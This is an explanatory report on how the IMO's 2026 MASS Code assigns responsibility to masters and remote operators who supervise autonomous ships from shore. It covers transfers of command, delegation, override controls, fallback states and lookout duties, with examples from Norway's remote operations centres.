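# Assigning legal responsibility to people who supervise autonomous ships and AI agents remotely

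## Autonomous ships and the people who supervise them

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. Software may steer it, manage its engines or keep it clear of other traffic, while people follow the voyage from a remote operations centre (ROC), where they can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has begun to write rules for such ships. Its voluntary *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026.

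Most maritime law presumes a crew on board under a master, who has overall command of the ship and responsibility for it. When the work moves ashore, lawmakers must decide who is in charge, what that person must be able to do, what training the job requires, and who pays or faces punishment after an accident. The person ashore may be the master or a remote operator, which the Code defines as a qualified person employed or engaged to operate some or all of a ship's functions from a ROC. Either is a remote supervisor when overseeing a ship from land.

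### A ship in the North Sea and a control room in Horten

Reach Remote 1 is a 24-metre vessel with no crew on board. The Naval Architect's *Preview* (2025) describes it as a hybrid diesel-electric vessel with scientific sensors, garages for two underwater robots and the gear to launch and recover them. Its Norwegian operator, Reach Subsea, took delivery in January 2025 and uses it to survey the seabed and inspect offshore gas equipment. The navigators work in Horten, Norway, in a control room run by Massterly, a joint venture of the ship-technology maker Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen.

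Two companies can operate different parts of such a ship at the same time. According to Kongsberg Maritime's *Delivering two more Uncrewed Vessels to REACH Subsea*, Massterly handles navigation and ship operations for the third and fourth vessels in the series, while Reach Subsea handles the underwater robots and the data.

At first a support vessel had to accompany Reach Remote 1. In October 2025 Reach Subsea announced that the ship had a Norwegian permit to sail without one (*Reach Remote 1*, 2025). According to Kongsberg Maritime, which designed the ship and has an interest in its success, the Norwegian Maritime Authority first asked for extensive reporting and risk assessments. The ship's early jobs included a reservoir survey for Shell at the Ormen Lange gas field and work for Equinor and TotalEnergies. Seagulls nested on its satellite antennas and occasionally disrupted the connection,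 a serious problem because people ashore see and command the ship through that link.

The Horten centre also monitors three electric cargo vessels. Kongsberg Maritime lists them as Yara Birkeland, which carries containers between Herøya and Brevik, and Marit and Therese, which cross between Moss and Horten for the grocery group ASKO. The chief engineer's job was the first to move ashore. According to Kongsberg Maritime, the engineer can monitor and control the power management, ballast water and deck machinery of all three ships from one desk. The screens show alarms, camera feeds and drawings of each ship's layout. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* describes a cautious build-up from approval for one ship in July 2025 to two ships per operator in October and a three-ship trial from February 2026. During the first three-ship shift, the technician on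 duty, Kenneth Vestly, worked with crews who were still on the bridges. He said that dialogue with them made the arrangement work, and that the room would be "quite lonely" without it.

In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes the design the developers are aiming for. A shore crew would normally see only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship ran into difficulty, the system would alert the crew and switch their screens to a full view of that ship. If several ships needed help at once, another shore crew would take over some of them. The move to an empty bridge had not yet happened in July 2026, when Marit still carried two people while awaiting final approval.

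### Remote control, supervision and full autonomy

A ship connected to a remote control centre can operate in three ways. In remote control, a person ashore gives the steering and engine commands. In supervision, software decides and acts while a person watches and can step in. In full autonomy, the software handles the situation without human intervention. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a control centre's work as ranging from passive monitoring to direct control, with an intermediate mode in which the operator gives instructions to a whole fleet. A supervisor cannot simply switch to direct control, because taking over from the automation requires coordination between person and machine. One operator may work in all of these modes during a single watch.

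Everyday usage blurs the distinction between autonomous and remotely operated ships. In *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026), the British regulator, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, calls Reach Remote 1 "fully autonomous", although the ship's Norwegian permit is for operation entirely by remote means. The difference would matter a good deal after a collision, because "fully autonomous" suggests that nobody was steering, while the permit's wording suggests that somebody was.

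The IMO first classified autonomous ships on a scale of four degrees of autonomy, which it used from 2018 in a review of its treaties called the regulatory scoping exercise.

| Degree | Seafarers on board | Who or what controls the ship |
|---|---|---|
| One | Yes, ready to take control | The seafarers, with automated processes and decision support; some operations may at times run unsupervised |
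| Two | Yes, available to take control | People at another location |
| Three | No | People at another location |
| Four | Not specified | The ship's operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself |

The scale served to test treaty texts against hypothetical ships, and it fits real ones less well. During the Horten trial, people ashore monitored Yara Birkeland's engineering while people on the bridge navigated, so no single degree describes the whole ship. The scale also has no clear place for software that navigates while a person ashore stands ready to intervene, which is the arrangement most developers are aiming for.

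The adopted Code replaces the degrees of autonomy with a function-by-function approach. A process or piece of equipment is "autonomous" if its makers have designed and verified it to determine control actions, under specified conditions, without human intervention. A "control action" can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying that decision out. Governments should apply the Code to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even where people on board handle the others. A ship counts as a MASS only if the technology augments or replaces something the onboard crew would otherwise do, so advanced automation alone is not enough.

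Every maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) should carry a record that summarizes which tasks are assigned to people and which to machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. This summary is far more useful to an investigator than the ship's degree of autonomy, because it shows whether a person or a machine was supposed to be doing the task that went wrong.

### Who makes the rules

Rules for ships come from IMO, flag States and coastal States. IMO's member States negotiate international texts in committees. The Maritime Safety Committee handles safety and security, including the training of seafarers, according to IMO's *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC)*. The Legal Committee deals with liability and compensation, and the Facilitation Committee with the formalities of ships entering and leaving port. The flag State, the country where an owner registers a ship, turns those texts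 into national law and certifies the ship. IMO texts call the flag State's maritime authority the Administration. A coastal State has powers over foreign ships in the waters off its shores.

Norway certified Reach Remote 1 using IMO guidelines for approving designs that depart from the standard rules, and the classification society DNV carried out the surveys. When Reach Subsea wanted to work in British waters, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency accepted the Norwegian certification without repeating the checks, because the IMO guidelines were close to its own. This arrangement was a choice by two friendly regulators with similar rules. A ship that called at ten countries could not count on every regulator making the same choice, which is the practical case for an international code.

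Four treaties provide the legal background. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) divides rights and duties between flag States and coastal States, and requires flag States to put each ship in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. The Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) sets out what seafarers must know and how they must keep watch. The collision regulations (COLREG) cover lookout, safe speed and which vessel gives way.

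These treaties still bind the States that have joined them. The Code supplements them where they deal inadequately with remote or autonomous operation. It applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, generally those of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages, and only where the Administration finds that compliance with the existing instruments is impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover warships or government ships in non-commercial service. IMO's resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships too, as far as practicable.

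### Four things the law can assign

The question "Who is responsible?" is imprecise in law because a legal system can assign at least four separate kinds of responsibility. Suppose an operator ashore overlooks an alarm and an uncrewed ship runs into a fishing boat.

The operator may have had a duty, such as keeping a proper watch or calling the master. The operator may also have needed a qualification before starting the job, such as a certificate or a number of months at sea. Civil liability determines who compensates the fishermen, which in shipping is usually the shipowner. Criminal or disciplinary responsibility determines whether the State may prosecute the operator or withdraw a certificate.

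Duties, qualification requirements, civil liability and criminal liability can each fall on a different person. A shipowner may have to pay all the compensation although nobody committed an offence. An operator may lose a certificate and owe the victims nothing. A rule may also impose a duty on a person without setting any qualification for it, which is a real danger with a job as new as remote supervision. IMO (2026) announced that the master keeps "overall responsibility for the ship at all times", on board or not, but "responsibility" there could mean any of the four. The Code itself mainly covers duties and qualifications and contains no rules on liability.

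### From the scoping exercise to a binding code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) ran its scoping exercises on autonomous ships from 2018 to 2022, according to Von Ah (2025) in *Coast Guard*, testimony to Congress for the US Government Accountability Office. Three IMO committees each reviewed the treaties in their charge, and IMO's *Autonomous shipping* collects their three reports, on safety, on port formalities, and on liability and compensation. The committees' priorities included clarifying the role of the master, the role of remote operators, and whether remote operators count as seafarers. In 2019, the Maritime Safety Committee approved interim guidelines for trials at sea. It later concluded that a new instrument could close many of the gaps in the treaties.

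The Committee adopted the voluntary Code at its 111th session, which ended on 22 May 2026. The Code uses "should" throughout, but its drafters wrote it so that it could later become mandatory. The Committee's then chair told Von Ah's office that it was important to get the voluntary version right the first time because major changes could be difficult later. Much of the 2026 wording may therefore remain when the Code becomes mandatory.

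States will collect data on how the voluntary Code works during an experience-building phase between the two versions. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), the Committee agreed to establish the phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for it. The Committee left five tasks to its next session, MSC 112: the framework, a reporting template, specifications for a shared store of data, precise requests to the other IMO bodies that will review the Code, and an updated list of the documents to consider during the phase. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists that session for 14 to 18 December 2026, so the Committee had not decided on these tasks by early December. States have been free to use the Code since July, but they have had no agreed format for reporting what they learn.

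Under the road map, the Committee will begin work on the mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 together with a new chapter of SOLAS, and bring both into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption, with the option of revisiting it. The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the phase. One Sea, an industry association, asked for strict timelines so that the mandatory code would not be delayed, while one view expressed at the meeting was that the 2030 date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules. The sceptics have a good argument, since there will be no template before the end of 2026 and drafters starting in 2028 may therefore have little more than a year of comparable data.

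### How many ships, and where

IMO describes the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited" but gives no worldwide figure. Von Ah told Congress in December 2025 that their use was not widespread. The US Coast Guard's local port captains have received 48 requests involving autonomous ship technology since 2024, but a request may concern a single test.

Norway has the best-documented fleet. Reach Remote 1 sails with no one aboard, while the three electric cargo vessels still carry people. Reach Remote 2 flies the Australian flag and began work in Australia in December 2025; one of its later operations lasted 26 days. In Britain, MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) reports a five-day demonstration in June 2026 in which a control centre in Plymouth ran the uncrewed vessel Pioneer at 16 to 20 nautical miles offshore.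 Haagensen, an executive of the survey company Ocean Infinity, writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* (2026) that several of the company's coastal surveillance vessels in the Middle East can operate at the same time under one centre ashore. Japan has run trials with four vessels and two control centres, and Russia has reported to the IMO on autonomous ships under its flag.

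Few of these vessels are the ocean-going cargo ships that IMO wrote the Code for. A 24-metre survey vessel is almost certainly below 500 gross tonnage, and the electric ships monitored from Horten sail between Norwegian ports. Unless governments accept the invitation to apply the Code to smaller vessels, and do something similar for domestic voyages, much of the practical experience of supervising ships from land will fall outside the phase that IMO set up to collect it.

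## Naming one responsible person

Anyone drafting rules for remotely supervised ships must first decide who is in charge. The law could keep a human master, make the remote operator at the controls responsible, or put an organisation in charge, such as the company that runs the control room. IMO chose the master, but took years to settle what the word means for someone who works in an office. *Report of IMO meeting September 2019*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF, 2019), lists the meaning of "master" among the potential gaps in the treaties, and IMO (2022) still listed it as a high-priority gap.

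### Why IMO kept the master

Article 94(4) of UNCLOS obliges every flag State to ensure that each of its ships is "in the charge of a master and officers who possess appropriate qualifications", in particular in seamanship, navigation, communications and marine engineering. The flag State must also require them to know and observe the international rules on safety of life, collisions and pollution. IMO's committees cannot amend UNCLOS, and the preamble to the MASS Code accepts that the Code and the ships using it must conform to the convention. If the Code had allowed ships to operate without a master, flag States that permitted this would have breached UNCLOS. When the Maritime Safety Committee discussed the final draft in May 2026, one State asked for consistency with UNCLOS, particularly on the responsibilities of the flag State and the master, according to IMO's report of the session.

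An organisation cannot satisfy article 94(4) by itself, because a company cannot hold a qualification in seamanship. Putting the organisation itself in charge would also leave nobody with the standing to refuse an unsafe order. Shipping law gives the master overriding authority on safety, so a master can refuse an owner's order to sail into a storm. The Code requires the Company to maintain this principle in its safety management system. The principle may matter even more ashore, where the master could work down the corridor from the managers who want the ship to arrive on time.

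A remote operator could hold the right qualifications, but a ship may have several operators, sometimes from different companies, as on some of Reach Subsea's vessels. If each operator were responsible only for their own functions, nobody would have the duty to weigh one function against another. For example, an engineer might want to stop an overheating engine just when the navigator needs power to avoid a tanker.

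Keeping the master also avoided a great deal of redrafting, because existing treaties place many duties on the master by name, including the SOLAS duty to help people in distress. IMO's Code repeats that duty for MASS and calls for a ship-specific plan that enables the master to carry it out. These duties would not have applied to a new "responsible person" unless governments had amended each treaty.

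### The master's role, rule by rule

Under paragraph 8.7.3 of the Code, a human master should be responsible for a MASS in every mode of operation and have the means to intervene when necessary. The word "human" matters because the Code defines an "agent" as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions". Software can therefore be responsible for steering in the sense that steering is its task, but it cannot be the master.

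The other main rules are in paragraphs 14.2.1.10 to 14.2.1.15. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), a draft submission that Germany shared with other EU governments in March 2025, contains some of the reasoning behind them. Its listed co-sponsors are the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), ITF and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners.

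The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whether a person or a system is steering. An earlier draft of the rule also gave the master "ultimate responsibility and authority over any operational decisions". The co-sponsors cut that phrase to simplify the text, so the rule now covers only responsibility, and the chapter on safety management covers authority.

The master may be on board or at a ROC, but should be on board whenever crew or other people are, to ensure the safety of personnel and operations. Nautilus International's *Union gets results for seafarer safety at IMO committee* calls this a "firm decision" that the union had argued strongly for. The Committee reaffirmed it in May 2026, according to Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code*. Another proposal would have given the crew on board authority to overrule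 remote operators when people's safety was at stake. The co-sponsors replaced it with a call for clear lines of authority and responsibility, because they did not want authority to depend simply on a person's location.

A ship may have several masters during one voyage but only one at a time. The co-sponsors wanted to allow a succession of masters only if the Administration approved the manning levels, but the adopted paragraph omits this condition.

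Under paragraph 14.2.1.15, a new master should have the time, resources and procedures needed to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the ROC before assuming responsibility. This applies when command passes to a ROC, within a ROC or between two ROCs. Situational awareness means knowing the ship's surroundings and the condition of its systems, understanding their significance, and anticipating what will happen next.

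Other chapters give the master specific duties. Navigation software should not be able to use a voyage plan, or any change to one, until the master has verified and approved it. The software should alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the plan. The master should receive alerts at all times and, in an emergency, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over.

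### One voyage with three transfers of command

Suppose a cargo ship leaves port with master A and two crew members, sails overnight with nobody on board, and takes on master D and a pilot before it arrives. Two control centres take turns supervising the ship during the night. The company's procedures specify when each transfer happens.

| Time | What happens | Master |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The ship sails with A and the crew on board | A |
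| 09:20 | B, at the first ROC, begins to study the ship's data | A |
| 09:40 | An operator at the first ROC takes over the steering | A |
| 09:50 | A and the crew leave by boat: **first transfer** | B |
| 21:30 | C, at the second ROC, begins the handover briefing | B |
| 22:00 | B and C agree that command has passed: **second transfer** | C |
| 22:03 | Steering control moves to the second ROC | C |
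| 05:45 | C briefs D by telephone | C |
| 06:30 | D and the pilot climb aboard: **third transfer** | D |
| 06:40 | D takes over the steering on the bridge | D |

Between 09:40 and 09:50, an operator ashore steers the ship while its master, A, is on board. The Code permits this because it allows remote operators and onboard crew to share a watch. If the ship hits a yacht at 09:45, A is the master responsible for safe operation, although the operator ashore gave the steering command and may have breached a separate duty. A could not simply have passed command to B ashore at 09:40, because A and the crew were still on board and the presence rule requires the master to be on board whenever anyone else is. Read strictly, the rule allows command to pass ashore only when the last person leaves the ship.

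The three minutes after 22:00 are more troubling. C is the master but cannot steer, because the first ROC still has control and, under the Code, two locations should not be able to exercise control at once. C therefore lacks the means to intervene that paragraph 8.7.3 calls for, while B has those means but is no longer in command. After a collision at 22:02, B and C could each plausibly argue that the other was responsible.

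This doubt arises because the Code covers the transfer of command and the transfer of operation in different chapters, with no provision that they should happen together. Under chapter 18, the ROC and the ship should both clearly indicate where control lies, but the paragraphs on command contain no similar provision for indicating who the master is. An investigator should be able to reconstruct where each command came from using the ship's data logs, but may have to get the master's name from the company's own records.

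Paragraph 14.2.1.15 covers command that passes to, within or between ROCs, but it does not mention the third transfer, from a ROC back to the ship. The Council of the EU paper had called for proper familiarisation for every combination, including this one. D's claim to a thorough briefing therefore rests on company procedure and good seamanship, even though D's handover is perhaps the hardest of the three. D has to climb from a boat to an unfamiliar bridge, close to port and with traffic all around.

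A flag State or company could remove most of the doubt with a default rule that the outgoing master keeps command until the incoming master has working controls and has accepted command in a recorded message. If the connection failed during the transfer, the outgoing master would still be in command. The rule would need one exception, for a fire or power failure that disables the outgoing master's ROC. The Code says that a safe transfer of operation should be possible even then, but the outgoing master might be unable to hand over command, so the company would have to name a successor in advance.

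### Pilots, technicians and castaways

The presence rule applies when there are "crew or persons" on board, and "persons" is a broad term. The Code's definition of third parties mentions pilots and people on board for maintenance. Read literally, the rule would require the master to be on board even when a technician boards an uncrewed ship for twenty minutes to clear debris from an antenna. It would also require the master to be there whenever a pilot boards, which could remove much of the economic benefit of an uncrewed ship on any route with compulsory pilotage.

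The rule that the master should be physically present when there are people on board conflicts with the provisions on rescue. Under chapter 21, people the ship has retrieved from the sea should have information and arrangements for communicating with a remote operations centre, which make most sense if no master is on board. But survivors are persons on board, so under the presence rule the master should be there too, which is impossible in mid-ocean. The rule is sensibly read as covering only people whose presence the company has planned, but its wording does not include that limit. Drafters of the mandatory code could add an exception for survivors and decide separately how the rule applies to pilots and technicians.

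### One master, several ships

The Code allows a ship only one master at a time, but it does not prohibit a master from being responsible for several ships. IMO had been considering this arrangement for years. At its second session, in April 2023, a joint working group of the safety, legal and facilitation committees supported in principle letting one master be responsible for several MASS at the same time, but left the committees to work out the conditions. The Maritime Safety Committee agreed later that year.

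According to the Council of the EU paper, the detailed discussion had still not taken place by March 2025, and the draft Code had no provisions on the subject. The co-sponsors proposed leaving the subject until the experience-building phase. Nautilus International reports that IMO deferred it until after the Code's adoption.

The Code does not specify whether one master may command several ships, so companies and unions can interpret it differently. A company can point out that nothing in it forbids a master from commanding four ships, and that the chapter on alerts provides for workstations that show alerts from several ships. A union can reply that the co-sponsors understood the Code to maintain current requirements and safe manning principles until IMO had studied the matter. The union's argument is weaker on the text but stronger on the history. A flag State will have to choose between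 the two interpretations when it approves the ship's manning.

The choice matters in an emergency. If one of the four ships catches fire, under the Code their master should be able to take control of it until the fire is out. The other three ships still need a master during that time. A colleague can take command of them, but only after becoming familiar with each ship and its situation. Unless a standby master already knows the ships, the first master must neglect either the fire or the other three ships.

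### What the master may delegate

On a conventional ship, an officer keeps the watch while the master sleeps, under standing orders that specify when to wake the master. The master remains responsible throughout. The same arrangement can work ashore. According to IMO, one of its working groups discussed delegating the master's tasks and duties in the autumn of 2025, and in May 2026 the Committee agreed that the Code needed no separate provisions on delegation "at this stage".

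The decision is defensible for ordinary watchkeeping, where seafarers can rely on long practice. It is harder to defend for tasks the Code assigns specifically to the master. For example, if the navigation software proposes a new route around a storm at 03:00, the Code requires the master's approval, including verification that the plan is correct. It does not specify whether the operator on watch must wake the master or may approve the route under a standing order. It also does not specify whether the master could approve in advance any change of less than ten miles, which would in effect delegate the decision to the software. A company could present this blanket permission as the master's approval even though no person had looked at the route.

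The vocabulary adds to the uncertainty. In April 2026, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies raised the draft's use of "remote operator", "ROC operator", "operator" and "human operator" in IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026). The adopted text defines "remote operator" but not "master", and its chapter on alerts still refers to "the operator responsible for the MASS". This phrase could suggest a second responsible person, alongside the master, whom the Code makes responsible at all times. It probably means only the person at the controls, but a master's lawyer could use it in the master's defence.

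### Can a person ashore be a master at all?

The Code assumes that the answer is yes. But a voluntary code cannot change the meaning of UNCLOS, and a court could disagree.

The wording of article 94(4) supports treating a person ashore as the master. It requires a ship to be "in the charge of" a master but does not specify where the master must be. The same paragraph requires each ship to have suitable charts and navigational equipment "on board", so the treaty's drafters specified a location when they wanted one. The opposing argument is that in 1982 nobody needed to say that a master sailed with the ship. Article 98 limits the master's duty to rescue people to what is possible without serious danger to the ship, the crew or the passengers, and its drafters surely pictured someone on a bridge.

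The joint working group implicitly favoured the person ashore, since it supported having one master for several ships and nobody can be on two ships at once. Its members found it harder to say which existing rules would still apply to a master ashore. Marine Link reported an IMO group's position that STCW, the main treaty on seafarers' training and qualifications, does not apply to masters and operators at a ROC, so the new Code would have to cover their training, certification and competence. The joint group's third session also had on its agenda the case of a ROC outside the flag State, according to IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. UNCLOS gives the flag State jurisdiction over a ship's master, but a flag State cannot send its police into a control room in another country.

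Shipmasters had reservations at first. In *MASS* (January 2023), Captain Elsayed calls the master's role, responsibility and location a critical safety concern and argues for adequate crewing as a precaution. Two years later, the shipmasters' federation (IFSMA) and the transport workers' federation co-sponsored a text that allowed the master to work from a remote operations centre. IFSMA's *New International Framework to Regulate MASS* (2026) repeats without objection IMO's statement that the master keeps overall responsibility "even if not on board the ship". The organisations seem to have accepted that the master may work ashore and turned to the conditions, above all the presence rule and the number of ships.

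Companies that operate these vessels worry less about whether a person ashore can be a master than about what that person could later have to answer for, including in a criminal court. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA) represents offshore contractors, and its February *MASS Committee Minutes* (2025) record a continuing discussion of whether ROC staff need to be qualified masters, with the legal and liability issues unresolved. By December the committee was debating what the role of master would mean in law for remote operations. IMCA's *MASS Committee 17 December 2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025) report that members cited Brazil and the United Kingdom, where operators must designate a responsible person onshore, and that operators were hesitant to take risks without clear regulatory backing.

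*Remote Master and Autonomous Navigation*, a presentation that compares the conventional master with the remote operator, lists the master's duties as the safety of the ship, its seaworthiness, the enforcement of flag State law on board, and accountability to coastal and port States. A person ashore with a good connection can make navigational decisions. Seaworthiness is more difficult because it includes the condition of the cargo, the equipment and the working spaces, which a conventional master can inspect in person. A port inspector who boards an uncrewed ship will also want to meet someone there. A master ashore would have to rely on other people to carry out these duties, so the rules on delegation matter most for masters ashore, whom the Code newly allows.

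In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026), working from the last draft before adoption, argues that the requirement of human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist in practice under the Code. The requirement and the definition conflict less than this suggests, because the Code defines "autonomous" by who or what determines an action, and a person may be responsible for an action that someone or something else decided. Masters, for example, have always been responsible for watches that others kept while they slept. The main difficulty is that a master can question and train a junior officer but may have no comparable way to judge a navigation program.

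Friedman also suggests that keeping a human in charge might help to solve a problem with how UNCLOS defines marine pollution, despite the conceptual difficulties. The treaty defines it as something that humans introduce into the sea. If a ship's software alone caused an oil spill, a State might argue that no "pollution" had occurred and that some of the treaty's duties did not apply. A named master would make that argument harder to sustain, although a court might well reject it anyway because people build, own and dispatch the ship.

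Other States will also influence whether the master ashore counts as a master. Article 94(5) of UNCLOS requires flag States to conform to "generally accepted" international regulations, procedures and practices. A new, voluntary code is weak evidence of general acceptance, and a mandatory code with wide support would be much stronger evidence. For now, a flag State can appoint a master ashore and use the text of article 94(4) to defend the appointment, but it cannot assume that every coastal State will agree. At the May 2026 session, the State that asked for consistency with UNCLOS also reiterated its right to regulate the entry of MASS into its waters.

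## Making sure the supervisor can intervene

Oversight is nominal when the person formally responsible, such as a ship's master working ashore, lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome. IMO's Code is meant to prevent this through provisions on information, alerts, override controls and how the ship behaves when nobody ashore can reach it. A surveyor can inspect most of this equipment, but it is much harder to establish whether a person can use it in the minutes before a collision. The evidence on that comes mostly from small simulator experiments.

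### Understanding, verifying and overriding

Under paragraph 8.7.1 of IMO's Code, the people managing a MASS, on board or ashore, should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise it, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it "if required". Operators need to see the reasons for the software's decisions to know when to override it. Suppose navigation software turns a ship to starboard for no obvious reason. The operator should be able to find out that the software has detected a fishing boat, check this against the radar and the cameras, and put the ship back on course if the "boat" is a patch of heavy rain.

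Section 10.7 contains the matching expectations for software. Designers should ensure that the software delivers accurate, timely and unambiguous information and lets operators check its performance at any time, so that they can notice problems without waiting for an alert. Operators should be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption", and should get feedback on their commands.

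Chapter 18 covers the control station. From there, remote operators should be able to keep a watch, exchange information and commands with the ship, and see which systems they can control. They should also know when conditions on the ship or in the ROC fall outside the operational envelope, the documented conditions and limits within which the ship may operate. The station should also show the state of the connection, because a frozen camera picture of an empty sea looks the same as a live one.

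Under section 16.5, the override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to give the operator control "immediately". Independence guards against a fault that disables both the navigation software and the button for switching it off. It gives less protection to an operator ashore, whose command still has to travel over the data link, which may depend on a satellite.

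Alerts signal when the supervisor may need to use these powers. The examples in chapter 13 include a ship entering a fallback state or failing to enter one, a system about to exceed its design limits, the loss of backup equipment, and a power failure in the control room. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose a response. A sound should guide the operator to the right screen.

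The drafters had good reason to limit the number of alerts. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* lists alarm floods, fragmented interfaces and unreliable connections among the problems that add to an operator's burden when time is short. If a station shows alerts from several ships, it should sort them by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to another station. An abnormal condition that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, a category that in shipping calls for immediate attention. Passing alerts to another station helps only if someone there has time to deal with them, which depends on minimum staffing.

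### When the link or the software fails

A supervisor cannot override a ship remotely when the connection is lost. The Code addresses this with a fallback state, a predefined safe condition that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its operational envelope. Depending on the ship and the place, this might mean holding position, slowing down, anchoring or following a safe track.

A fault in one system does not necessarily put the ship into a fallback state. If one of two radars fails but the ship can still operate within its envelope, IMO classes this as a "degraded state". Once the ship leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state and avoid harming people, other ships, infrastructure or the environment until normal operation resumes. The company should define in advance how the ship enters and leaves that state, in a form that people can test. The risk assessment may show that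 a ship needs more than one independent fallback state available at all times. There should also be contingency plans in case the fallback state itself fails.

Chapter 17 applies this to the data link. A single failure should not reduce the link's capacity, and if it does fall, the most important data should have priority. The company should monitor the link against stated requirements and have measures ready for a disconnection, including a fallback state when necessary.

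The ship should also be able to notify its remote operators that it has entered a fallback state. If it has lost its link to shore, it cannot do this, and the operators have to infer what it is doing from the loss of contact. They therefore need to know its predefined response well enough to warn other vessels or a coastguard about it.

Stopping can be the wrong response, even though it is the obvious fallback. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator scenario built around this problem. A small autonomous ferry crossing a canal detected a boat 40 metres away and slowed to a stop to let it pass. This put the ferry in the path of a second boat, and only a person could prevent the collision.

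How much a fallback state can achieve depends on where the ship is. A ship that loses its link in mid-ocean may be able to drift for hours without harming anyone, but on a river it may reach a bend or a bridge within a minute. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, assessed inland shipping for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch government's waterways agency. They concluded that a total loss of connection remains a critical concern, and that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track. The same reasoning applies to a seagoing ship in a port approach, so a flag State could reasonably allow an empty bridge for the ocean crossing but require someone on it for the last ten miles.

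### Always prepared, with ample time

Two paragraphs of IMO's Code are difficult to reconcile. Under paragraph 8.7.2, crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task", because operating a MASS without any human interaction has limitations. Under paragraph 8.7.4, they should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness and assume responsibility, but people who were always prepared would hardly need ample time.

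The Code does not rank the two paragraphs or specify how much time is "ample", so after a collision each side would cite the paragraph that favored it. If the software handed over to an operator 40 seconds before impact, the company could argue that the operator should have been following the ship closely enough to take over at once. The operator could reply that 40 seconds is not ample time.

The more sensible reading is that paragraph 8.7.4 is a condition of paragraph 8.7.2. Being prepared then means being trained, rested, at the station and free of conflicting work, and the company and its designers must give the operator enough warning to make that preparation useful. A ship should therefore not operate where its software cannot give enough warning, and the company should write that limit into the operational envelope. If fog halves the distance at which the ship can identify small boats,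 the ship should slow down or a person should take direct control before an emergency arises.

Even so, "without risk to the outcome" is too strict a standard, since every transfer of control carries some risk. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, found that unsafe human actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. An emergency takeover combines the two. The word "immediately" in the override provision can also mislead, because a switch can transfer control instantly without giving the supervisor an understanding of the situation.

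A flag State could make "ample time" testable. The Code already calls for a Concept of Operations, a document describing the ship's characteristics and how people and systems share its operation. The State could require the company to report in this document the shortest warning the ship is designed to give and the longest time trained operators needed to respond in tests. If the response time exceeded the warning time, the operators would be supervising in name only, however good their equipment.

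### Keeping a lookout through cameras

A MASS should comply with the collision regulations, and IMO gives it no privileges over conventional ships. Two of the regulations are hard to apply to a ship with nobody on the bridge. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" appropriate to the circumstances, so that the situation and the risk of collision can be fully appraised. Under Rule 2, which concerns good seamanship, following the other rules does not excuse anyone who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or by the special circumstances of the case. Rule 2 also covers cases where a vessel must depart from the regulations to avoid immediate danger.

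Rule 5 places the lookout duty on the vessel and does not specify where the lookout must stand. Someone watching live video from the ship is looking at the sea, at least in an ordinary sense, and someone listening through a loudspeaker can hear another ship's fog signal. If the ship had cameras but no microphones, people in the control room could not hear that signal. The phrase "all available means" clearly covers radar and cameras, but "as well as" suggests that these supplement human sight and hearing rather than replace them.

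The quality of the information reaching the operator matters as much as the type of equipment. Spray on a lens, glare or a compressed picture can hide a kayak that a person on the bridge would have seen. An operator ashore also cannot feel the ship roll or the engine vibrate. Lynch argues in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* that losing these physical cues will make decisions harder and operators more dependent on technology. If that technology has a fault, the operator may have no other source to check it against.

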